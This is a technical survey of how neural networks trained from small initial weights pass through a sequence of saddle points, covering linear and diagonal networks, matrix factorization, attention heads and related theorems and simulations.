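The smallest allowed value of the exponent γ is 1 − 1/D, because a lower value makes the network's initial output grow without limit as the network widens. For D = 4 and γ = 0.75, going from 10 to 1,000 hidden units per layer reduces the distance to the nearest minimum by a factor of about 5.6 and increases the distance to the nearest saddle by a factor of about 1.8. For γ = 2, the same change reduces the distance to the nearest saddle by a factor of ten.

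When D is 3 or more, every layer's gradient is zero if the first and last weight matrices are both zero, even if the middle layers are not close to zero. The first and last matrices each have a number of entries proportional to w, so their combined size scales as w^((1−γ)/2), which is the distance to the saddle given in the table.

The distances in the table are proved, while the last column comes partly from theory and partly from simulation. For γ < 1, existing results on the lazy regime imply that the matrix product follows the path it would take if gradient flow acted on it directly, so depth changes only the speed. For the other two regimes, Jacot and colleagues relied on training runs with D = 4, widths of 10, 100 and 1,000, and ten random starts each. At γ = 1, the plateaus were about as long at width 1,000 as at width 100. At larger γ, they grew longer with width.

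### The path to the first saddle

Jacot and colleagues fixed the width and let the starting weights shrink to zero. Their theorem applies to any smooth convex loss of the network's matrix product, provided the zero matrix does not minimize the loss. The gradient of the loss at the zero matrix replaces C, and its largest singular value must be unique.

When gradient flow starts from ε times a fixed set of Gaussian weights, the network stays near the origin for a time that grows without limit as ε goes to zero. In this limit, the weights then escape along a path that is the same for every random start, except for a rotation that mixes the hidden units and leaves the network's function unchanged. Along this path the network behaves as if it had only one unit in each hidden layer. If the path converges to a finite point short of the global minimum, that point is a saddle where every weight matrix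 has rank one.

The escape time is of order log(1/ε) for D = 2 and ε^(−(D−2)) for deeper networks. The aligned theory gives the same dependence, but this result does not require the initial weights to be aligned or even balanced. The limiting path is balanced because it starts at the origin, where all layers are zero.

The proof compares the loss near the origin with its lowest-order approximation, which contains products of D weights. For this approximation, Jacot and colleagues identified the fastest ways to leave the origin, each of which involves a single mode. They then showed that each sufficiently fast escape path of the approximation corresponds to exactly one escape path of the true loss. Gradient flow from random weights leaves at almost the highest possible speed, so it must follow one of these single-mode paths.

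For D = 2 and D = 3, the theorem holds with probability one. For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues proved only that the probability is at least one half. They could not rule out that training gets stuck at the origin or at another saddle connected to it, though they conjecture that this never happens.

### The conjecture about later saddles

They also conjecture that the process repeats. From the rank-one saddle, the weights should follow a path available to a network with two units per hidden layer, reach a saddle of rank two, and continue in this way to a global minimum. For losses without a finite minimum, the last path may instead go to infinity.

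One of two obstacles to a proof is the direction in which training arrives at the next saddle. If the weights had no component along the escape direction, they would never leave the saddle. Gaussian initialization makes this impossible at the origin when D is 2 or 3, but by the next saddle the weights are the result of a long deterministic process. Adding a little random noise near each saddle would solve this problem, but it would also change the algorithm.

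The other obstacle arises in networks with D > 2. At the origin, all derivatives of the loss below order D vanish, so the loss has a uniform shape in every direction. At the rank-one saddle, the loss curves upwards along directions that would change the mode already learned, but its second derivatives still vanish along the directions of escape. Fast and very slow motions occur together, so the method that worked at the origin does not directly apply.

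Jacot and colleagues tested the conjecture on matrix completion. In one experiment, a network with D = 4 and 100 units per hidden layer learned a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3. With γ = 2, each starting weight had a standard deviation of 0.01. The training loss showed three plateaus, which they matched to the origin, a rank-one saddle and a rank-two saddle.

The other experiment tested which solution the network reaches. The target was a 30 × 30 matrix of rank 1, and the network was trained on 20 percent of its entries. These 180 numbers are more than the 59 needed to specify a rank-one matrix of this size. Results were averaged over seven random starts for each value of γ. With large starting weights, the learned matrix had almost full rank, and its error on the hidden entries was about as large as the error from predicting zero everywhere, or larger. With small starting weights, the error was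 close to zero. The transition between the two outcomes was sharper in wider networks.

The lazy limit explains why large starting weights fail. If gradient flow acts directly on the matrix product, it changes only the entries that appear in the loss, and the hidden entries keep their random starting values. A network with small starting weights builds its output one mode at a time, and each mode affects the whole matrix. This is an advantage only if the target has low rank, but the training time grows without limit as the starting weights shrink.

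### Training as a greedy algorithm

Li, Luo and Lyu (2020), in *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization*, described the sequence of saddles as an explicit algorithm, greedy low-rank learning. Their main model writes a symmetric matrix W with no negative eigenvalues as UUᵀ and minimizes a smooth convex loss f(W). The number of columns in U limits the rank of W. The algorithm adds columns one at a time:

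1. Start with W = 0 and no columns.
2. Calculate −∇f(W), the direction in which the loss falls fastest. If it has no positive eigenvalue, W is optimal and the algorithm stops.
3. Otherwise, take the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, multiply it by a very small number and add it to U as a new column.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns until the gradient is zero, then return to step 2.

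When f is half the squared distance to a fully known matrix, −∇f(0) is that matrix, so the first column grows along the matrix's strongest direction. After that, −∇f(W) is the part of the matrix not yet learned, and the next column grows along the strongest direction of that part. Ordinary gradient flow started from a small multiple of the identity learns the same components in the same order, and they grow along the logistic curves of the aligned theory.

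When some entries are unknown, later components can change earlier ones, so step 4 trains all the columns together. Rank-one matrix pursuit, an older method, adds directions in a similar way but then adjusts only their coefficients. In Li and colleagues' experiments, greedy low-rank learning recovered low-rank matrices more accurately, though it can take more computation.

For the first column, they proved that the path of gradient flow approaches that of the algorithm as the initial matrix shrinks to zero. The result requires the largest eigenvalue of −∇f(0) to be positive and unique, and the initial matrix to have some component along the corresponding eigenvector. The error bound shrinks slowly with the size of the initial matrix. If the two largest eigenvalues are 4 and 2, the bound is proportional to the 0.2 power of that size, so making the initial matrix a hundred times smaller reduces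 the bound only by a factor of 2.5.

If the first saddle candidate already minimizes f, training ends there with a rank-one solution, whatever other solutions exist. Li and colleagues used this to construct a counterexample to the conjecture about the smallest sum of singular values, which experiments by Arora and colleagues had already given reason to doubt. If the candidate does not minimize f, gradient flow from a random start will eventually leave it, because the flow converges to such a saddle with probability zero.

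For later columns, they proved that gradient flow again follows the algorithm, provided it arrives at each saddle with a large enough component along the next escape direction. They assumed this condition rather than proving it, so the first of Jacot and colleagues' obstacles remains. A numerical test supports the assumption. On a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 with 30 percent of its entries known, Li and colleagues compared the whole path of gradient descent with that of the algorithm, using 20 random starts for each size of starting weights. The distance between the paths shrank towards zero as the starting weights became smaller.

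### A proof of the full sequence in matrix sensing

Jin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Incremental Learning of Gradient Descent*, removed the assumption about arrival for a class of matrix sensing problems. The task in matrix sensing is to recover an unknown matrix from many weighted sums of its entries. Here the unknown matrix is symmetric, with rank r and distinct positive eigenvalues. The model is again UUᵀ, trained by gradient descent with a finite learning rate.

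They proved that, for small enough starting weights, the product comes close to the best rank-one solution, then the best rank-two solution, and so on up to rank r. Here "best" means the lowest loss among matrices of at most that rank. The distance from each solution goes to zero with ε. If U has fewer than r columns, training converges to the best solution of the highest rank that U allows.

For each rank k, the proof splits the weights into a part that acts on the k strongest directions of the unknown matrix and a remainder. The remainder grows exponentially more slowly and is still negligible when the first part gets near the best rank-k solution. The weights then move toward that solution as they would in a network with only k hidden units, so they can come arbitrarily close to it before the next direction grows. The proof requires the initial weights to have some overlap with the k strongest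 directions for every k, which Gaussian weights have with high probability.

The main restriction is that the measurements must preserve the squared size of every low-rank matrix up to a fraction δ, a condition known as the restricted isometry property. Jin and colleagues require δ to be at most 10⁻¹²/(κ^4.5 r), where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest gap between successive eigenvalues, counting zero as the last eigenvalue. For eigenvalues 4, 2 and 1, κ is 4, so δ can be at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the learning rate must be below about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. These constants probably reflect the method of proof more than the behaviour of gradient descent, but they make the theorem's conditions far from those of ordinary training.

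Matrix completion does not satisfy the condition, because a matrix whose only nonzero entry is hidden has rank one but every measurement of it is zero. The theorem therefore does not cover the completion experiments of Jacot and colleagues or Li and colleagues, where the evidence for the later saddles remains numerical. There are proofs of the whole sequence that do not need this condition for diagonal networks, a simpler model in which every weight matrix is diagonal.

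## Diagonal networks, where the whole sequence is proved, 2022–2026

A diagonal linear network predicts β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d, like linear regression, but each coefficient β_i is a product of its own trainable weights. At depth D = 2, β_i = u_i v_i. Each hidden unit receives only one input, so the first weight matrix is diagonal.

A diagonal network has fixed directions, and training changes only the sizes of its coefficients, whereas a hidden unit in a full network can turn towards any input direction. The coefficients still affect each other if the inputs are correlated, because a change in one changes the error that drives the others. This makes the model harder to analyse than an aligned network, whose modes never interact, but theorists can still prove the whole sequence of saddles. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (Kumar and Haupt, 2025) describes such a proof for deeper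 networks in general as an open problem.

### Accumulated gradients and a threshold

Let c_i be the average of x_i times the target, and let g_i be the average of x_i times the remaining error. For the squared loss, g = c − Σβ. At D = 2, gradient flow gives

du_i/dt = g_i v_i and dv_i/dt = g_i u_i.

So u_i + v_i grows at relative rate g_i, and u_i − v_i shrinks at the same rate. Let G_i be the total of g_i accumulated since the start of training. If every u_i starts at √2 α and every v_i at zero, then u_i + v_i = √2 α e^(G_i) and u_i − v_i = √2 α e^(−G_i). The product u_i v_i is a quarter of the difference between the squares of these two expressions, which gives

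β_i = α² sinh(2G_i).

This formula is exact for any inputs. The interactions between coefficients enter only through g.

For small α, β_i stays tiny until G_i is close to ln(1/α) or −ln(1/α), so it helps to measure both time and accumulated gradient in units of ln(1/α), with z_i = G_i / ln(1/α). With α = 10⁻⁶, β_i is 0.0000005 at z_i = 0.5, about 0.03 at 0.9, 0.5 at 1 and 2 at 1.05. In the limit as α goes to zero, β_i is zero while z_i is between −1 and 1, can take any positive value at z_i = 1, and any negative value at z_i = −1.

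An active coefficient has weights of ordinary size, so it adjusts to a change in the error within a time that doesn't depend on α. An inactive one needs a time proportional to ln(1/α) to become active. Training therefore alternates between long plateaus in the loss, during which the z_i of the inactive coefficients change at constant rates, and quick refits of the active coefficients. With uncorrelated inputs, coefficient i becomes active at time 1/|c_i|, as in the limit that Gidel and colleagues found for separate modes.

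### Coefficients that only grow

Berthier (2022), in *Incremental Learning in Diagonal Linear Networks*, gave the first complete description for coefficients that interact. He used the simpler form β_i = u_i²/4, which cannot become negative and obeys

dβ_i/dt = β_i g_i.

This is a Lotka–Volterra equation from biology, where β_i is the size of a population and the correlations between inputs describe how species affect each other. A coefficient that starts at ε stays near zero until its accumulated gradient reaches ln(1/ε).

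Berthier assumed that every input correlates positively with the target and that no two inputs correlate positively with each other. Under these assumptions, learning one coefficient can only help the others grow. He proved that all coefficients increase throughout training and that, at each stage, the active ones minimize the loss with the rest held at zero.

For example, suppose two inputs have variance 1 and correlation −0.5, and their correlations with the target are 1 and 0.2. The coefficient β₁ switches on at time 1, in units of ln(1/ε), when β₂ has covered a fifth of the distance to its threshold. Learning β₁ raises g₂ from 0.2 to 0.7, so β₂ switches on at time 2.14 instead of at time 5. β₁ then rises from 1 to 1.47.

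Coefficients are therefore not always learned in order of importance. In one of Berthier's simulations with four coefficients, the last to switch on was the second largest in the final solution and reduced the loss the most.

### The algorithm for general data

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) removed the restriction on correlations and allowed any number of examples and inputs. It assumes only that the inputs are in general position, which rules out exact coincidences and holds with probability one for data from a continuous distribution. This condition is far weaker than the one Jin and colleagues needed for matrix sensing.

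They proved that, as α goes to zero, training follows this algorithm:

1. Start with all β_i and z_i at zero.
2. Calculate g = c − Σβ. If every g_i is zero, stop.
3. Let each z_i change at rate g_i until one of them is about to leave the range from −1 to 1. This is the next jump time.
4. Minimize the loss over β, with β_i ≥ 0 where z_i = 1, β_i ≤ 0 where z_i = −1, and β_i = 0 elsewhere. Return to step 2.

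Every solution from step 4 except the last is a saddle of the network's loss. The loss falls at every jump, and the algorithm ends after a finite number of jumps. As α shrinks, the network converges to its limit uniformly over any bounded period that excludes small intervals around the jumps. Pesme and Flammarion did not prove how fast this happens, and in their simulations the network matched the limit less closely after each saddle.

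They learned after submitting the paper that the same algorithm already existed in compressed sensing, the study of recovering signals from few measurements. Researchers in that field had designed it to find solutions with few nonzero coefficients.

### A coefficient that switches off

The sign restrictions in step 4 can force a coefficient back to zero. Pesme and Flammarion illustrate this with two inputs. One entry of their printed input matrix, −0.2, must be 0.1 to produce the saddles they report. With that correction, the inputs have variances 1 and 0.1, the average of x₁x₂ is 0.2, and the correct coefficients are −0.2 and 2. This gives c = (0.2, 0.16).

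At first z₁ rises at a rate of 0.2 and z₂ at 0.16, so z₁ reaches 1 at time 5, when z₂ is 0.8. The best value of β₁ alone is 0.2, which has the wrong sign because x₁ correlates positively with the target only through its correlation with x₂. With β₁ = 0.2, g₂ falls to 0.16 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, and z₂ needs another 0.2/0.12 = 1.67 time units to reach 1.

β₂ now grows, and the best β₁ for a given β₂ is 0.2 − 0.2β₂, which reaches zero when β₂ = 1. The loss would fall further if β₁ became negative, but since β₁ = α² sinh(2G₁), this can happen only after G₁ drops from about ln(1/α) to below zero. That takes far longer than the refit, so β₁ stops at zero while β₂ continues to 1.6.

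At this saddle g₁ = 0.2 − 0.2 × 1.6 = −0.12. The variable z₁ has to move from 1 to −1, which takes 2/0.12 = 16.67 units of time. Then β₁ becomes nonzero again, this time with the correct sign.

| Time, in units of ln(1/α) | β₁ | β₂ | g₁ | g₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 5 to 6.67 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 6.67 to 23.33 | 0 | 1.6 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.012 |
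| after 23.33 | −0.2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learning can therefore remove components as well as add them, even though the loss never rises. In this example, the number of active coefficients is 0, 1, 1 and 2. In other simulations by Pesme and Flammarion, several coefficients switched off at once. A component the network learns early may be absent from the final solution.

The algorithm removes coefficients only when inputs are substantially correlated. Pesme and Flammarion proved that if the inputs are nearly uncorrelated and the target depends on r of them with clearly different coefficients, the algorithm takes exactly r steps and adds one coefficient at each.

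### Permanent removal, and why history matters

A coefficient can also switch off permanently. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) work through a case with four coefficients and two training examples in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization*. The inputs are (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) with target 1 and (0.5, 1, 0.1, 0.7) with target 0. They sum over the examples instead of averaging, which only rescales time.

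| Time | Coefficients | g | z at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) | (1, 0.5, 0.7, 0) |
| 1 to 4 | (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | (0, −0.3, 0.1, −0.28) | (1, −0.4, 1, −0.84) |
| 4 to 5.63 | (0, 0, 1.4, 0) | (−0.05, −0.13, 0, −0.098) | (0.92, −0.61, 1, −1) |
| after 5.63 | (0, 0, 1.43, −0.20) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | |

At time 4, β₃ switches on. Without a sign restriction, the best fit with β₁ and β₃ would have β₁ = −0.4, so β₁ drops to zero. At the current rate, β₁ would take another 40 time units to return with a negative sign, but β₄ switches on after 1.63 units and completes the fit.

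The second row also shows why the current gradient alone does not determine which coefficient switches on next. At that saddle, the loss curves downwards most steeply along β₂, where g is −0.3. But β₃, where g is 0.1, switches on next because it had already covered 70 percent of the distance to its threshold during the first stage. A greedy method that added the coefficient with the largest current gradient in magnitude would choose β₁ and then β₂, and finish at (1.33, −0.67, 0, 0).

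Pesme and Flammarion therefore reject, for diagonal networks, the common idea that training leaves each saddle along its steepest direction. Li and colleagues use that idea in their greedy algorithm for full matrices, under an assumption about how training arrives at each saddle. Their assumption excludes cases like this example, where the weights of β₂ are vanishingly small compared with those of β₃ when training reaches the saddle.

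Zhao and colleagues simulated this example with starting weights of about 10⁻⁶⁰, using 200-digit arithmetic, and obtained the predicted coefficients at all three stages after the start. In one departure from the theory, β₁ settled near −10⁻⁶ when it switched off, instead of first shrinking back to its starting size. They attribute this to the finite learning rate, since only gradient flow exactly preserves the quantities that prevent an early change of sign.

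### The end point and the Lasso

When there are more inputs than examples, many sets of coefficients usually fit the data exactly. Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm ends at the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. In the four-coefficient example this sum is 1.63, against 2 for the greedy solution. Earlier work had identified this end point, and the algorithm added a description of the path to it. Li and colleagues' counterexample rules out the corresponding claim for full matrices, in which the sum of singular values replaces the ℓ1 norm.

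The Lasso, a standard regression method, minimizes the loss plus λ times the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients. As λ falls from a large value, coefficients enter the solution and sometimes leave it. Statisticians compute this path with the LARS algorithm, which resembles the algorithm for diagonal networks.

The Lasso and the network differ in how they use the gradient. In the Lasso, a coefficient can be nonzero only if its current g_i equals λ or −λ. If λ = 1/t, this means t times the current g_i is 1 or −1. In the network, g_i accumulated over training has to reach 1 or −1. The Lasso path is continuous and can start from any λ, whereas the network's next jump depends on its history.

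In the two-coefficient example, the Lasso brings in β₁ at 1/λ = 5 and β₂ at 6.67, removes β₁ at 8.33, and brings it back with a negative sign at 25. The network makes the same changes in the same order, but removes β₁ at 6.67 and brings it back at 23.33.

Berthier proved that, under his assumptions, the coefficients averaged over training up to time t exactly equal the Lasso solution with λ = 1/t if all coefficients start equal. In the example with negatively correlated inputs, β₁ is 0 until time 1 and then 1 until time 2.14, so its average at time 2.14 is 0.53. The Lasso solution with λ = 1/2.14 also has β₁ = 0.53.

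The end point also depends on the optimizer. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) analyses a model of Muon training with noisy gradients. For diagonal networks, a penalty based on |β_i|^(1+1/D) replaces the ℓ1 norm. At D = 2 the power is 1.5, which favours sparse solutions less strongly than the ℓ1 norm does.

### Deeper diagonal networks

Pesme and Flammarion noted that their result also covers deeper diagonal networks in which the weights within each product are equal. Zhao and colleagues extended the result to products of three or more weights that start in almost any proportions.

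With three weights a, b and c, the equation for c is dc/dt = abg. Gradient flow keeps a² − c² and b² − c² constant, so a and b are functions of c. Let c be the weight that starts closest to zero, and write c = αx, where α is the initialization scale. Then

dx/dt = αg √(x² + μ₁²) √(x² + μ₂²),

where μ₁² and μ₂² are the conserved differences divided by α². The coefficient becomes visible when x goes to infinity, which happens once α times the accumulated gradient reaches

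T = ∫ dx / (√(x² + μ₁²) √(x² + μ₂²)),

with the integral running from the starting value of x to infinity. Zhao and colleagues describe T as a distance and g as a speed. The wait is proportional to 1/α instead of ln(1/α), the same dependence as in a full network with D = 3.

The distance now depends on the starting weights. If a and b both start at αm and c starts at zero, then T = π/(2m), so doubling m halves the distance. At D = 2, doubling a starting weight adds only a constant to ln(1/α) and has no effect in the limit. If c doesn't start at zero, the distances to positive and negative values also differ.

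The deeper network follows the same algorithm with these distances as thresholds. It ends at the exact fit that minimizes a weighted ℓ1 norm, in which each coefficient's absolute value is multiplied by its threshold. The starting proportions can therefore change which inputs the final solution uses. If β₁ in the four-coefficient example has half the threshold of the others, it switches on at time 0.5, and β₄ reaches its threshold before β₃ does. Training ends at (1, 0, 0, −0.71), where β₁, which previously disappeared for good, is the largest coefficient.

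Zhao and colleagues also trained a three-layer diagonal network with eight coefficients on three examples, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁴. Multiplying one coefficient's starting weights by five made that coefficient switch on first, as the theory predicted. Their theorem still requires gradient flow and starting weights that tend to zero.

*Transformers learn through gradual rank increase* (2023) goes beyond linear models. It proves that, in a class of models with diagonal weights, each stage adds at most one new coordinate. Pesme and Flammarion point out that this generality requires stronger assumptions about the path of training.

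### Mirror flows and the matrix case

*Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien, 2026) derived the threshold mechanism from a more general principle. A mirror flow applies the gradient to a transformed version of the parameters. For the diagonal network at D = 2, the transformed parameter is the accumulated gradient G_i, and the formula β_i = α² sinh(2G_i) converts it back.

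A similar limit has been proved for a broad class of mirror flows with quadratic losses when training starts close to the boundary of the allowed region. At almost every moment, the parameters minimize the loss over a set that depends on the accumulated gradient, and learning proceeds in stages as this set changes. For diagonal networks, the result no longer requires the inputs to be in general position. However, the convergence is weaker because it holds on average over time instead of uniformly between jumps.

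Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien also studied a mirror flow on symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues. The rank rises in stages, but the matrix keeps changing slowly between the jumps because its directions can turn as the gradient accumulates. Learning in stages therefore doesn't require training to stop at a series of saddles. This flow is related to matrix factorization but differs from it, and they warn against extrapolating from diagonal networks to matrix factorization or other architectures.

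### Large and small starts in high dimensions

Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied random data as the numbers of examples and inputs go to infinity in a fixed ratio. They used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces many interacting coefficients with one typical coefficient driven by random noise. Their model includes weight decay of strength λ, which continually shrinks the weights.

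With small starting weights, there is a search phase in which the loss barely changes, followed by a descent phase on the timescale ln(1/α). If data are unlimited, a coefficient with true value β* switches on at about

t = 2 ln(1/α)/(|β*| − λ).

For α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, this gives 15 for a true value of 1 and 35 for a true value of 0.5. Coefficients with true values below 0.1 never switch on.

With large starting weights, the network begins in the lazy regime and fits the data within a time of order 1/α². If there are fewer examples than inputs, it predicts new data poorly at this point. Weight decay shrinks the influence of the starting weights, and at about t = 2 ln(α)/λ the network moves quickly to a solution with few large coefficients. For α = 100 and λ = 0.1, the initial fit takes about 0.0001 time units and the later change comes at about 92. Nishiyama and Imaizumi connect this delayed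 change to grokking, in which a network starts to predict new data well only long after it has fitted its training data. All coefficients make the later change at the same time, whereas with small starting weights each switches at its own time.

Without weight decay, and with fewer examples than inputs, smaller starting weights lead to more accurate solutions when most of the true coefficients are zero, but training converges more slowly, even after it has left the first plateau. In a test on gene expression data with 100 examples and 200 inputs, the final errors agreed closely with the theory. Training was again slower with smaller starting weights, although the measured convergence rates differed from the predicted ones.

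The derivation of these timescales is heuristic. Nishiyama and Imaizumi proved the underlying mean-field equations only for a modified network that cuts off very large weights, and only over a fixed length of time. Their proof does not cover the limit α → 0, because the waits of length ln(1/α) grow without bound in that limit.

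## Networks with nonlinear units and attention, 2022–2026

On each plateau, a linear network computes a low-rank fit to the data. Rank alone doesn't describe what a network of nonlinear units computes, so Zhang and colleagues count units instead. Their theory covers layers whose output is

φ(x; u₁)v₁ + φ(x; u₂)v₂ + … + φ(x; u_H)v_H.

Here uᵢ and vᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of unit i, and φ is the function each unit computes. A unit can be a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that slides across an image) or an attention head (a part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in a sequence).

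One paper argues that a network trained from small weights often first learns a function that one unit could compute, then a function that needs two, and so on. It proves that the necessary saddles and the paths between them exist in networks of any depth. To argue that training follows these paths, it relies on calculations for two-layer networks with weights near zero, heuristic arguments and simulations.

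### Narrow networks inside wide ones

A network with one hidden unit that has trained until its gradient is zero probably still makes errors, because most tasks need more than one unit. Adding a second unit with zero weights doesn't change the network's function or the existing gradients, and the new unit's gradient is also zero. But the loss could fall further if the new unit's weights grew in the right direction, so the best solution of the narrow network is typically a saddle point of the wider network's loss.

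Fukumizu and Amari had described this construction and a second one that splits a unit into two copies. Zhang and colleagues added two more for units with special properties, and matched each construction with a relation between weights that gradient flow preserves.

| Property of the units | Extra unit that leaves the function unchanged | Relation that gradient flow preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Any | A copy that shares an existing unit's outgoing weights | Two units have equal weights |
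| Some incoming weights give zero output for every input | A unit with those incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | The unit keeps those weights |
| Output is proportional to the size of the incoming weights, as with ReLU | A rescaled copy of an existing unit | Two units have proportional weights |
| Output is linear in the incoming weights | A combination of existing units | One unit's weights are a fixed combination of the others' |

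Two units with equal weights also have equal gradients, so they stay equal for the rest of training and act as one unit. An invariant manifold is a set of weights that gradient flow cannot leave. If 49 of a network's 50 units have zero weights, the network is on an invariant manifold where it trains exactly as a one-unit network would, so its effective width is one.

In a saddle-to-saddle transition, the weights leave a saddle of effective width h and stay close to a manifold of effective width h + 1 as they move towards the next saddle, which is a solution that h + 1 units could represent. These transitions therefore require training to start near a manifold with fewer effective units than the task needs, and each escape to stay close to a manifold with only a few more units. Large random starting weights are not near any such manifold. If a single unit can fit the data, as in a linear network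 with one output, there are no intermediate saddles.

Zhang and colleagues do not know whether their list of constructions is complete. If it is, then during every plateau caused by a saddle, the network is computing something a narrower network could compute.

### Separation between directions and between units

In a linear layer, all units grow fastest along the strongest mode, so the layer approaches rank one. Different directions grow on different timescales because the modes in the data differ in strength.

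Some units have an output that is quadratic in their incoming weights, so doubling those weights quadruples the output. Examples include a neuron that squares the weighted sum of its inputs and a head of linear attention. An attention head scores each pair of positions in a sequence using two sets of weights, known as keys and queries. Standard attention passes these scores through a softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. Linear attention omits this step. Each score contains a key weight multiplied by a query weight, so the head is quadratic in its incoming weights.

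When all the weights of such a unit are small, their growth rates are products of two small numbers. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², with the solution

v(t) = 1/(1/v(0) − t).

The table follows two units that start at 0.01 and 0.008.

| Time | Unit that starts at 0.01 | Unit that starts at 0.008 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.67 |
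| 90 | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.29 |
| 99 | 1.0 | 0.038 | 0.04 |

Under the linear equation dv/dt = v, the ratio would stay at 0.8. Here each unit's relative growth rate equals v, so the larger unit pulls ahead. Smaller initial values widen the gap. If both units start a hundred times smaller, the second is at only 0.0004 when the first reaches 1.

Zhang and colleagues derived the same behaviour for complete quadratic units with many incoming weights. When one unit's weights reach order one, the weights of all the others are still of order ε, the size of the starting weights. The timescale separation is between units and comes from differences in their starting weights. The data still influence the direction in which the leading unit grows.

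In a linear network, each stage of training adds one rank to the weights, spread over all the hidden units, whereas in a quadratic network, the weights of one hidden unit grow large at each stage and those of the unused units stay near zero. This makes the unused units easier to remove after training.

### Testing the two mechanisms

The two mechanisms predict different effects of width. In a linear network, extra units grow along the same modes at the same rates, so they should make little difference. Extra quadratic units are more random draws from the same distribution, so the largest starting values are closer together.

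For example, suppose the units' values start with a standard deviation of 0.01 and follow dv/dt = v². Among 10 units, the two largest starting values are on average about 0.015 and 0.010, and units that start there reach full size at about t = 65 and t = 100. Among 100 units, the two largest are about 0.025 and 0.021, and the times are about 40 and 47, so the gap shrinks from 35 time units to 7.

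Zhang and colleagues confirmed both predictions in simulations. Widening a linear network hardly changed its loss curve, while adding heads to a linear attention model shortened its plateaus. The attention model read a list of input-output pairs that followed a linear rule, different for each list, and predicted the output for a new input.

Further experiments varied the data, using linear networks with 100 units and attention models with 25 heads. The three mode strengths followed a power law, such as 1, 1/2 and 1/3 before scaling. A flatter power law shortened the plateaus in both models. With equal strengths, a linear network has only its initial plateau, but the attention model still learned in stages. A stepwise fall in the loss therefore does not prove that the data contain components of different strengths.

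Another experiment started linear networks from large, low-rank weights with a small perturbation added. These weights were far from any saddle but close to an invariant manifold. The loss dropped exponentially at first, with no initial plateau, and then fell in the usual steps. When the starting weights already had the rank the task required, the loss fell exponentially throughout, and the network still reached a low-rank solution. This network had learned features, although researchers often take an exponential loss curve as a sign of lazy training.

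Linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units both showed two plateaus when trained to distinguish pairs of MNIST digits, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁶. The strength that governs a linear network's second plateau was 3.90 for telling 0 from 1 but only 1.38 for telling 3 from 5, and the second plateau was longer for 3 and 5. The strengths for the first plateau were similar, at 4.20 and 4.62. The linear theory was therefore a useful guide to plateau length on real images, even for a ReLU network.

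### Why tanh networks can fail to learn in stages

Small starting weights don't guarantee that training passes through a sequence of saddles. A tanh network with small weights initially behaves like a linear one, so its weights become approximately rank one. But two tanh units with incoming weights u and 2u compute curves of different shapes, so their gradients are not proportional and the weights stop being approximately rank one as they grow. By then the network has left the first saddle, and it is not on a manifold that leads to the next.

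A tanh unit with zero weights stays at zero, so the second relation in the table holds for tanh networks. This doesn't produce a sequence of saddles, however, because the early, almost linear phase makes all the units grow together. Such a sequence requires growth that keeps the weights close to a manifold that the network has.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not have saddle-to-saddle dynamics in general. They trained one with 50 units on a target made from two tanh units. Its weights became rank one as predicted, but their theory could not predict what happened after the first drop in loss. When they replaced tanh(z) with z·tanh(z), which is approximately z² near zero, training proceeded in stages, with one large unit on the intermediate plateau and two at the end.

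This result is consistent with the 2013 simulations, in which a tanh network learned modes in the predicted order, because a linear network could perform the task in those simulations.

### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a general procedure for predicting the order, timing and size of the drops in loss. It applies to networks that have one hidden layer, start with small weights, train on squared loss, and use units that output zero when their incoming weights are zero.

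At any time, the procedure treats each unit as either dormant, with weights near zero, or active. A dormant unit's utility U is the average product of its output and the network's remaining error, calculated with the unit's weights rescaled to total length one. Utility is high if the unit's output would correct much of the error. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with every unit dormant.
2. Hold the active units fixed. Let each dormant unit turn in the direction that increases its utility, and add up its utility over time.
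3. When one unit's accumulated utility reaches its threshold, make that unit active.
4. Train all the active units together until the loss stops falling. Stop if the whole network is at a local minimum or no dormant units remain. Otherwise, recalculate the error and return to step 2.

Dormant units do not affect each other in step 2 because their combined output is too small to change the error. They keep their directions and accumulated growth from one round to the next. In step 4, an active unit can return to zero and become dormant again, as coefficients can in diagonal networks.

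The thresholds come from the growth of a dormant unit's total weight length ρ, which follows

dρ/dt = k ρ^(k−1) U.

The number k is the power with which utility grows when a small unit's weights grow. It is 2 for linear and ReLU units, and 3 for quadratic units and linear attention heads. Integrating from the starting length ρ₀ to 1 gives the threshold for k times the accumulated utility:

ln(1/ρ₀) for k = 2, and

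(ρ₀^(−(k−2)) − 1)/(k − 2) for k > 2.

These formulas also explain the difference between the two mechanisms that Zhang and colleagues describe. Suppose one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.008. For k = 2, their thresholds are 4.61 and 4.83, a difference of 5 percent. If both start a hundred times smaller, the difference falls to 2.4 percent, so with tiny starting weights the order depends mainly on utility, which depends on the data. For k = 3, the thresholds are 99 and 124, a difference of 25 percent, and it stays at 25 percent however small the starting weights become.

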